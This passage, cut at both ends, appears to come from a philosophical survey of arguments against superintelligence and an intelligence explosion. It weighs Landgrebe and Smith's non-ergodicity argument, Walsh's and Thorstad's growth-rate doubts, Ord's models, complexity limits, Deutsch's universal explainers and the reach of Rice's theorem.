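3. No machine can model them adequately.
4. So no machine can cope as people do.

Simon thinks the argument works only if "cope" changes its meaning. People deal with hurricanes and stock market crashes without predicting them precisely. They board up windows, buy insurance and consult forecasts, the best of which come from imperfect computer models. If this counts as coping, a machine could do it without an adequate model, so the second line is false. If coping requires an adequate model, people don't cope either, so the first line is false.

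People also meet situations they have not experienced before, and the world is as non-ergodic for them as it is for a machine. If these conditions made intelligence impossible for all learners, people could not be intelligent either. Human intelligence therefore counts heavily against any argument that relies on the environment alone.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on a relevant difference between brains and computers. In their October 2026 paper, they say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. They think a computer cannot do this because it can only run a model that somebody has specified or that an algorithm has fitted to data. "Without any preparation" is an exaggeration, since brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and, in adults, decades of learning. But evolution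 may have given brains an ability that computers lack.

Landgrebe and Smith do not identify a mechanism for the human ability to cope with the world without first having a complete theory of it. As materialists, they think that this ability results from ordinary physical processes. Human success shows that some physical system can do this, but not that a computer can. To exclude computers, they would have to show that the ability depends on features that no program could have or imitate well enough.

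Simon doubts that computers would be excluded even if a system had to be fully complex itself to be intelligent. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, patterns can grow, interact and change in ways that arguably meet all seven conditions for complexity within the simulation. Training a neural network is non-ergodic, because it can settle into one of many solutions and stay there, and it can also be chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith would still class these systems as logic systems, because they run on explicit rules. But if running on explicit rules is enough to exclude them, the seven conditions do not distinguish brains from computers.

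Simon's other candidate is a neural organoid, a small cluster of living nerve cells that researchers grow in a laboratory and can to some extent program. It is as complex as any other living tissue. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could engineer intelligence this way either, because the engineers would still lack a model to work from. Yet people have produced complex systems without models for thousands of years. For example, dog breeders made sheepdogs out of the descendants of wolves by choosing which animals to mate, without any equations for a dog's brain.

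## Arguments from computing cost, growth rates and physical limits

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could engineer a machine as intelligent as a person. Other sceptics expect such machines, or accept that they are possible, but argue that research costs, growth rates and the limits of physics make an intelligence explosion improbable.

### Superhuman AI without runaway growth

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. But he doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, and thought people might have to program much of the progress themselves.

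Walsh accuses believers in a singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Learning to recognize speech does not teach a system to design better learning algorithms. People can also learn French or the piano, but they find it much harder to learn how to learn better in general, and average IQ scores rose by only about three points a decade over the last century.

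Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies with Good's point that a machine better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research. But he admits that further improvement may not be possible, and calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's six objections.

Some of Walsh's evidence is now out of date. He wrote that human designers had made every improvement to deep learning. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI now helps with AI research, for example by finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices and by writing code for new AI systems. Walsh can still doubt that each improvement will make the next one easier.

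Walsh also argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still could not play chess. But a dog lacks the ability that extra speed would multiply. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog.

### Gains that get smaller

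In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott objects that if each machine improves on the last by less and less, the improvements may never add up to superintelligence. For example, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … stays below 1 however many terms are added, because each term covers only half of the remaining distance.

Chalmers had described a similar case himself. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. This process could continue forever, but intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started.

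Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked the minimum gain δ, which every new generation adds by definition. This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but a definition cannot guarantee that such machines will exist. Chalmers still needs the premise that each machine can create a successor with a gain of at least δ. He derives this premise from his proportionality thesis, and McDermott can deny it.

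Even if the gains shrink, they could still produce superintelligence, because the limit on their total might be far above the human level. If each gain is half the last, they add up to twice the first gain. If each is 99 per cent of the last, they add up to 100 times the first gain. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …. But this series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100, so even a process without a limit could take too long to matter.

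To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in their ability to design things meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He also doubts that the difference was small. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

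Chalmers also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to producing the most intelligent system possible. That seems right, but it supports the possibility of superintelligence more than it supports rapid progress toward it.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth rates their argument requires. He does not say that such an explosion is physically impossible, and he grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence.

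The growth rates proposed for a singularity are very high. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Thorstad says that most people who believe in a singularity expect faster growth than that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such projections to a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2026 there are a little over 8 billion people.

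This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's model, but Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so a thousandfold increase over 20 years would be fast enough for his argument.

Thorstad expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

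AI research may be different, because better AI can supply more researchers. Ord describes models in which this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much. For example, a doubling that takes 1.4 times as much work takes 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long, while one that takes three times as much work takes 1.5 times as long.

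Thorstad's figure for computer chips is well below that line. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold increase means each doubling took only about 15 per cent more work than the last. This doesn't prove that AI research will accelerate, because the calculation leaves out money, materials and experiments, as well as the effort researchers waste by duplicating one another's work. Ord adds that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that there is still no model of growing intelligence. But the difficulty of finding ideas doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

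Thorstad also uses the same eighteenfold rise in research effort against Bostrom, whose model assumes that recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supports this with Moore's law, assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that it did not, and that hardware is not intelligence. The first objection does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. After 21 doublings a chip has about two million times as many transistors, so the effort needed to add each one still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. The second objection is much more serious.

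### How to measure progress

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If general intelligence follows this pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

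Ord objects that whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the programs' odds of winning have grown exponentially. Thorstad could reply that believers still have to name a scale for general intelligence and explain why growth on it would have dramatic effects. Ord does not claim to have such a scale, and says that researchers do not even agree on what intelligence is.

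*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) measures intelligence by the ability to predict and plan. In one example, an object moves according to a simple chaotic equation. Measuring its starting position a million times more accurately extends the useful forecast from 49 seconds to 74. In another, once the chess program Stockfish was examining about half a million positions per move, doubling that number changed its choice of move only about 5 per cent of the time.

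The chess result shows diminishing returns from one method, but a better method can do more. AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* also concedes that small gains can matter. A player who chose a better move than the opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

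Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole can run at most ten times faster. AI researchers may similarly have to wait for new mines, chip factories and power stations. This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would take only days, but a weaker reason to doubt one that takes decades, since people could build many factories in that time and researchers might find methods that avoid the slowest step.

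### Infinite growth in finite time

Physical limits do rule out a literal singularity. Solomonoff's doublings, which start at two years and take half as long each time, would make computing speed infinite within four years. The argument against this is short:

1. According to known physics, a computer with a finite supply of energy can perform only finitely many operations per second.
2. Nothing travels faster than light, so people and machines could gather only a finite amount of energy within four years.
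3. Therefore, computing speed cannot become infinite within four years.

This argument is valid, and its premises are about as secure as any claims about the physical world, but the limit it relies on is very distant. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Leading AI chips perform roughly 10¹⁶, so their speed would have to double more than 100 times to reach that limit.

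More ordinary obstacles would break Solomonoff's pattern much sooner. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, which is too short to design, manufacture and install new processors. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months in total, and each later one takes a month. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but after a little over five years it is a million times its starting level.

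Ord defines the "generation time" as the time that one round of improvement takes. He proves that growth in such rounds can become infinite in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total. If every round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are. For example, if a machine's capability A increased by A² each year, it would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years, but it would never become infinite.

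Ord also points out that some measures can reach infinity without violating any law of physics. One is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite if the machine stops making them. The argument from finite energy therefore applies to computing speed, but not to every measure of progress.

Walsh accepts that the limits of intelligence may be far beyond the human level, but he sees little reason to assume that they must be. Lloyd's calculation gives a reason to assume this about speed, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the quality of reasoning.

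### Computational complexity

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that designing a mind becomes harder too quickly for an intelligence explosion to occur. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes his argument at length and replies to it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that an AI could copy itself, so its successor need not be less intelligent.

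Naam's figure also fits badly with his assumptions. If a team with intelligence 1 built an AI with intelligence 2, the team completed a task of difficulty 4. In the same time, an AI twice as capable could complete a task of difficulty 8, which is enough to build a successor with intelligence √8, or about 2.8. If every generation starts from nothing and has the same amount of time, the next machines reach about 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, approaching a limit of 4. But if each generation adds to its predecessor's work, the machines after the first reach about 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and there is no limit. This steady growth would become an explosion only if the generations also got shorter or the machines acquired more computers. Branwen notes that Naam holds computing resources fixed.

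Branwen also reconstructs a more general argument, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to perform are computationally hard, such as NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such problems only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, even in the long run.
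5. So intelligent machines will make little difference to the world.

The third line of argument has some truth to it. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But this limit applies to a fixed method, and often only to exact answers in the worst cases. Nobody could check every route through even 30 cities, but researchers have used better methods to find the shortest route through 85,900. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Agents can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor.

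Walsh accepts that approximations often work, but he says that even a superhuman machine could not approximate some classes of problems well. He is probably right, but people cannot solve those problems well either. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems quickly, because their imperfect methods would only need to be better than ours.

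Branwen rejects the fourth line of argument because small advantages can have large effects. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at about 2882. At these ratings, Komodo would be expected to score about 94 per cent against Carlsen and, ignoring draws, to win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. Branwen also compares people with cats. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and the extra neurons probably brought diminishing returns, but people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet.

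The chess example is less useful when the task is to build a better machine. A slightly better player can take the whole prize in a contest, but a small advantage in medical research may not be enough to cure a disease. Small advantages might therefore let machines outcompete people without producing rapid self-improvement. This objection does not refute Branwen's modest conclusion that we can learn little about what AI can achieve from complexity theory alone.

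### Faith and the burden of proof

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who believe in a singularity do so on faith. They are concerned with "weighty-and-unseen" propositions, which entail that some momentous being exists or that some momentous event occurs, though nobody has yet seen it. They recognize three views of how someone might justify believing such a proposition:

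- Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument.
- Empiricists require direct perception of the being or event.
- Fideists accept belief without evidence, or even against it.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord find no good argument for believing in a singularity and no perceptual evidence of one. They conclude that believers are relying on faith alone (fideism), which may be acceptable in religion but not in science.

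This classification leaves out much of the evidence that people use to predict the future. Seismologists infer from past earthquakes and measurements of strain in the rock that California will have another large earthquake. They can neither prove this nor perceive the earthquake in advance, but nobody would call their prediction faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord could count it as rationalism, because the moderate version they describe requires only an "evident" argument. But probabilistic arguments for a singularity would then deserve the same consideration, and showing that they are weak would require a detailed reply like Thorstad's.

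They also use observation as evidence themselves, arguing against a singularity on the grounds that a sharp toddler is far better than any machine at communicating in natural language. If such observations can count against the prediction, others can count for it. This observation is also out of date, since language models now converse far better than toddlers.

Anyone who confidently denies that there will be a singularity would also struggle to meet this standard. They cannot perceive the whole of the coming century either, so they would need a proof. Selmer Bringsjord thinks he has one, but it depends on doubtful premises about computational classes. Strictly, the standard exempts denials, but only because it is defined to cover claims that entail a momentous event. A confident denial still needs evidence, just as an engineer who is certain that a dam will not burst needs evidence as much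 as one who is certain that it will. Someone without good evidence either way should suspend judgement.

Thorstad's standard is better because it allows for degrees of belief. He holds that extraordinary claims, meaning claims with a low initial probability, require extraordinary evidence. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if there will be a singularity as if there won't. By Bayes' theorem, someone who began with a probability of 1 per cent should move to about 9 per cent, and someone who began with 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

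Much therefore depends on the starting probability. Thorstad starts low because sustained growth at such rates would be so unusual, but someone who considers only Chalmers's slower version could reasonably start higher. Thorstad also says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, which goes beyond his main argument that Chalmers and Bostrom have not made a strong case for it. A weak case is a reason not to believe the hypothesis, but to be nearly certain that it is false, one must also defend the low starting probability.

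Chalmers argues that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now.

AI research itself may provide better evidence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. It recommends studying how much each generation improves, how long it takes, what resources it uses and whether progress in AI research carries over to other abilities. Larger gains in less time with the same resources would make Thorstad's position harder to defend. Chalmers's proportionality thesis would look doubtful if each generation needed more time and money than the last to achieve the same gains.

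## The assumptions that connect the theorems to real machines

Each formal argument so far combines a theorem with an assumption about how it applies to minds or machines. The arguments differ in how they describe the human mind and in what a machine would have to do to exceed it.

| Argument | Theorem | Bridge premise | View of the human mind | Sense of "exceeds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas, Penrose | A consistent formal system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence | People could see that the sentence is true, whatever the system | Not a computer | Proves truths the other cannot |
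| Bringsjord | Turing machines that write programs for one another stay at the Turing level | Superintelligence has to be super-Turing | Super-Turing | Belongs to a higher computational class |
| Wiedermann | More advice lets a machine solve more problems | Human intelligence reaches at most Σ₂, and machines have no practical way past it | Computational, with information from outside | Solves problems that people cannot solve even in principle |
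| Alexander | An agent that knows another's code and knows it to be truthful has the higher ordinal | Designers know both things about what they build | No claim | Has a higher ordinal |
| Mahoney | In a closed system, the complexity of version n grows no faster than log n | Greater ability requires greater complexity | No claim | Has greater algorithmic complexity |
| Hegelich and colleagues | A closed architecture cannot keep adding information that no program could derive | Open-ended intelligence requires such information | No claim | Never stops producing such information |
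| Benthall | The prior and the data determine the best prediction | The machine can change only itself | A predictor | Predicts better |
| Zenil and colleagues | Perfect training on a model's output reproduces the model | Developers rely on imitation alone | No claim | Does better on external tests |
| van Rooij and colleagues | No fast method learns every distribution of behaviour | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases | Computational | Undefined, since success means resembling people |
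| Landgrebe and Smith | Averages do not predict a single history of a non-ergodic process | Engineers need a predictive model of the brain and cannot get one | Physical, but too complex to model | Copes with the world better than people do |
| Complexity argument reconstructed by Branwen | NP-hard problems have no fast exact method, if P ≠ NP | Small gains bring small rewards | Subject to the same limits | Solves much larger problems |
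| Finite energy | Finite energy allows only finitely many operations per second | A singularity requires infinite speed | No claim | Computes infinitely fast |

The theorems are correct as the table states them, so the disputes concern the other columns.

### What counts as exceeding a person

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence could do what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organizing them better would improve it. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes this third form as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

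Most of the theorems place no limit on how fast a program runs or how many copies of it run at once. Suppose a program can do an engineer's job, and a company runs a thousand copies, each a thousand times faster than a person. In a year, they would do as much work as one engineer could do in a million years. Yet the system would still be at the Turing level, and its algorithmic complexity would hardly exceed that of a single copy. It might never solve a problem that people could not solve in principle. It would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but not in Bringsjord's or Wiedermann's.

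Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that speed is part of intelligence. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. Fox adds that a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual activity must also outperform them at those that require speed, such as bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two for the whole game.

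Comparing machines with people across many activities raises a different difficulty. Fox considers the possibility that neither exceeds the other overall, because for every activity at which machines dominate people, there is another at which people dominate machines. Fox thinks this position becomes harder to defend as machines overtake people in more fields. But Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so a machine that was far better than everyone at science, war and business would not meet it if it was slightly worse than the best people at judging perfume.

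Some sceptics accept that machines can surpass people in speed but not in quality of thought. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries that people lack the endurance, speed or calculating power to make, but he thinks this happens only in closed spaces, such as games with fixed rules or data that someone has already cleaned. In the 1980s, a program called BACON seemed to rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it data that already fitted them. In Collins's view, genuine discovery requires belonging to a community that decides what counts as data and invents language for unforeseen problems. If he is right, a machine working in isolation could not make genuine discoveries. To rule out every machine, Collins would also have to show that none could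 join such a community, which is a claim about how scientists and machines will work together, not a theorem.

### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, who proposed the physical Church–Turing thesis in its quantum form, holds that no mind could surpass people in kind. He does not deny that machines can think. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarizes a talk in which Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that AGIs are people. Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, asked him why they would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. The part of his answer that concerns hardware runs roughly as follows:

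1. Apart from limits on speed and memory, a human brain can run any program.
2. People can add speed and memory, because they can use the same technology as any faster thinker.
3. If some special part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight, it does so by exchanging signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job.
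4. So people, suitably equipped, can have any kind of thought that another being can have.

The other part concerns explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them. If we would still be unable to understand even with that help, then the world is not explicable, a claim he considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

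This position is more careful than ranking minds by computational class. Chalmers objected to Bringsjord that mice and Einstein belong to the same class, but Deutsch can explain the difference by their software. A wolf has inherited a sophisticated program that lets it hunt in a forest it has never seen, but it cannot tell a story about the hunt. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations arrives in a single jump, so a mind either has it or lacks it. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons.

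A person who keeps up with a machine by attaching its hardware has become a superintelligence, at least of the speed kind, so Deutsch's argument about hardware does not rule out machines that far exceed every person who has not done this. Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. One participant in the online discussion points out that a kindergarten child could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, and so perform any step that a computer performs, without any idea what the steps were for.

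Deutsch's reply to Rees also leaves out the possibility that an explanation involves nothing supernatural but has so many interlocking parts that no human could grasp it as a whole. Deutsch would presumably count this as a shortage of memory. But if the remedy is to enlarge the mind until it can hold the explanation, Rees was right about the minds we have now. Human experience cannot easily settle the matter, because people would not know about a concept that none of them could think of.

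Patel raises a more practical objection, citing a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults could not reliably do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that the obstacle for such a large group must be software, meaning ideas and culture, and that people can acquire new ideas. Patel answers that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, with a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that the differences between people are in the hardware. Deutsch responds that researchers have not controlled for every trait that affects how adults treat a child.

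The possibility of superintelligence does not depend on who is right about the twins. If only software separates most people from the inventor of quantum computing, then better software makes an enormous difference on the same hardware. A machine with software that much better than anyone's would exceed us in practice, even if we could in principle acquire the software too.

### Super-Turing processes in nature

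Bringsjord's secondary argument and Penrose's account of the mind both need human thought to go beyond what a Turing machine can compute. Fox gives a reason to doubt that anything physical does:

1. Quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe.
2. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system.
3. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer.
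4. So a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical process computes.

Fox compares this limit to a constant of nature such as the speed of light. It would apply even to someone who encoded a question in entangled particles, threw them into a black hole and decoded the answer from the radiation that came out. New technology could make some calculations much faster, as quantum computers do for factoring large numbers, but it would not make more problems computable.

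The argument depends on its premise about quantum mechanics, and Fox acknowledges that the true laws of physics are not yet known. Penrose expects a non-computable theory to replace quantum mechanics where gravity matters, so he would reject that premise. The argument also concerns only functions, which have one right output for each input, so it does not exclude random output such as the clicks of a Geiger counter.

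It is not obvious what would count as evidence of a super-Turing process. Suppose someone finds a box that accepts any computer program and shows a green light to indicate that the program will stop or a red light to indicate that it will run for ever. We could confirm a green light by running the program until it stopped. If the program stopped after a red light, we would know the box was wrong. But no amount of waiting could confirm a red light, because the program might still stop later. Confirming it would take a mathematical proof that the program never stops, and for some programs nobody may ever find one.

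No finite number of correct answers could prove that the box was super-Turing, since an ordinary computer could have the same answers stored in memory. The answers could still be strong evidence that something unusual was going on. If the box answered a hundred open yes-or-no questions and mathematicians later proved every answer right, luck would be a poor explanation, because coin tosses would get all hundred right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The main rival explanation would be a clever ordinary program. The best reason to reject it would be a physical theory that had passed other tests and implied that the process inside the box solves the halting problem, but no such theory exists.

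The same standard applies to people. Mathematicians have produced a finite number of proofs, so their successes cannot show that minds are super-Turing. Showing that would require identifying a physical process in the brain and having a well-tested theory of what it computes.

### Unlimited time and perfect consistency

Several of the theorems are about agents that never die, run out of memory or contradict themselves. Such idealizations can be reasonable, just as physicists ignore friction when it would change the answer only a little. A theorem's relevance to real machines depends on whether its conclusion about an ideal agent still holds approximately for a real one.

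The halting problem is decidable for any computer with a fixed limit on its memory. A computer with 300 bits of memory, including the memory for its program, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If it runs for more than 2³⁰⁰ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. A larger computer could therefore determine whether it stops by running a copy for 2³⁰⁰ steps, although this would take absurdly long.

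Limits on ideal agents also apply to real ones, but real agents may lack the abilities of ideal ones. If no program can solve a problem with unlimited time, no program can solve it in limited time. But an ideal mathematician's ability to recognize a Gödel sentence does not show that any living mathematician can do so. Lucas and Penrose need to show that people have an ability that machines lack, so they must infer a real ability from an ideal one, which is invalid.

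Perfect consistency is at least as unrealistic as unlimited time. An agent with complicated beliefs linking 300 yes-or-no questions might have to go through 2³⁰⁰ combinations of answers to check by brute force whether the beliefs can all be true. Better methods often help, but the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Any finite agent with complicated enough beliefs is therefore likely to hold some contradictions it has not noticed.

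The same gap affects Alexander's ranking of agents, because it assumes that each agent immediately knows everything that follows from what it knows. A real designer might need a thousand years to work out what its machine could find in an afternoon, and the machine would then be the better mathematician by any practical standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a safer idealization, since their imaginary engineer has an easier task than real ones. But proving that a problem is intractable does not establish how long it takes to solve at a particular size. For a problem of size n, a method that needs 2^(n/1000) steps is intractable, and one that needs n¹⁰ steps is tractable. Yet when n is 10,000, the first takes 1,024 steps and the second takes 10⁴⁰. Even a flawless proof of intractability would need actual running times for the relevant problem sizes before it could support a forecast about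 the next few decades.

### A theorem proves a conditional

A theorem and a valid argument together establish that the conclusion is true if the premises connecting the theorem to real machines are true. Someone who finds those premises convincing should accept the conclusion, but someone who cannot believe the conclusion can use the same argument to reject a premise, and logic alone does not determine which response is right.

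If a set of premises entails that superintelligence is impossible, the probability that the premises are all true cannot exceed the probability that superintelligence is impossible. Someone who gives impossibility a probability of 10 per cent must therefore give the premises at most 10 per cent. If they had previously found the premises 60 per cent likely, their two estimates conflict, and which one they should change depends on the independent evidence for the premises.

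Even when each premise of an argument is likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true can be much lower. If an argument has three independent premises and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because it could be true even if a premise is false.

An argument begs the question when the only reason to accept a premise is that one already accepts the conclusion. Every valid argument has premises that entail its conclusion, so entailment alone does not beg the question. Bringsjord's premise that superintelligence must be super-Turing may beg the question, because someone who thinks that people are at the Turing level, and that some of them are far more intelligent than others, has no reason to accept it. Fox describes a more extreme case, in which "intelligent" applies by definition only to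 biological species. It follows that no computer is intelligent, but not that there is any limit on what computers can do.

Believers in superintelligence can make the same mistake. If someone tells Penrose that engineers can reproduce human thought on an ordinary computer because the brain is just a computer, they have assumed what he denies.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list several dozen impossibility claims that matter for AI, note whether each has a proof, and show how often such results depend on conditions. The law of requisite variety, a limit on controllers, holds under perfect information and infinite speed. In a theorem that people cannot comprehend advanced AI, comprehending something means producing a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy annotate a result about the unpredictability of superhuman AI with the question "definition of superhuman?" They conclude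 that some of the theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. The list includes no claim that superintelligence is impossible. Several entries concern what people could predict, verify or control if it existed.

### Two famous impossibility proofs

Proofs of impossibility can succeed completely. For two thousand years, people tried to divide any given angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837, the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. The proof for an angle of 60° goes as follows:

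1. The tools draw only straight lines and circles. To calculate where these cross, one needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.
2. Anyone who trisected 60° would have an angle of 20°, and could then draw a length of y = 2 cos 20°.
3. By a standard formula of trigonometry, y³ − 3y − 1 = 0.
4. No fraction solves this equation. A cubic equation of this kind without a fractional solution has no solution that one can reach from whole numbers by the operations in step 1.
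5. So nobody can trisect 60° with these tools.

This proof needs no disputed bridge premise, because "compass", "unmarked ruler" and "trisect" all have exact definitions. The definitions also make clear what the theorem allows. Some angles, such as 90°, are easy to trisect with the permitted tools. Archimedes knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler with two marks on it. Even with an unmarked ruler, people can get as close to a third of an angle as they like.

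John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics shows what can go wrong. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists, including Einstein, suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result. In a 1932 book, von Neumann argued that no hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, and many physicists considered the question settled.

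Von Neumann's mathematics was correct, but it depended on an assumption about how values add in hidden states. Quantum mechanics implies that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average over many measurements is the sum of their averages. Von Neumann required the same of hidden states, in which every quantity has one definite value. For example, measuring a particle's spin in either of two perpendicular directions gives 1 or −1 in suitable units, while measuring the sum of the two spins gives √2 or −√2. But two values that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. No hidden state can meet the requirement, so von Neumann's conclusion follows.

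But there was no good reason for the requirement. Measuring the sum takes a different apparatus from measuring either part, so the individual results do not have to add up as long as the averages do. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, but few people noticed. In 1952, the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that matched the predictions of quantum mechanics, which von Neumann had supposedly proved impossible. The physicist John Bell explained the error in 1966. Some historians think von Neumann meant to exclude only a narrower class of theories, in which case others misapplied his theorem.

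The arguments about machines are more like von Neumann's proof than Wantzel's. Their theorems use exact definitions of "formal system", "program" and "complexity", but their conclusions also depend on premises about designers, intelligence and adequate models, terms that nobody has defined as exactly. The history of von Neumann's proof also shows that experts who understand the mathematics can accept a faulty premise for decades.

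### Undecidable does not mean impossible

A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case. Undecidability does not imply that AGI cannot exist, but some arguments against AGI depend on that inference. Most of these arguments rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

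Correct addition is an example:

1. Suppose that a checker can tell, for every program, whether it adds pairs of numbers correctly.
2. Take any program P and write a new program Q. When Q receives two numbers, it first runs P. If P stops, Q then adds the numbers.
3. If P stops, Q always adds correctly. If P runs for ever, Q never gives an answer.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore show whether P stops. This would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

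Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can decide, for every program, whether it adds correctly. Engineers can still build a calculator that adds, because they can write one program and prove that it is correct. As Fox stresses, the theorem does not prevent anyone from establishing that a particular program has a property.
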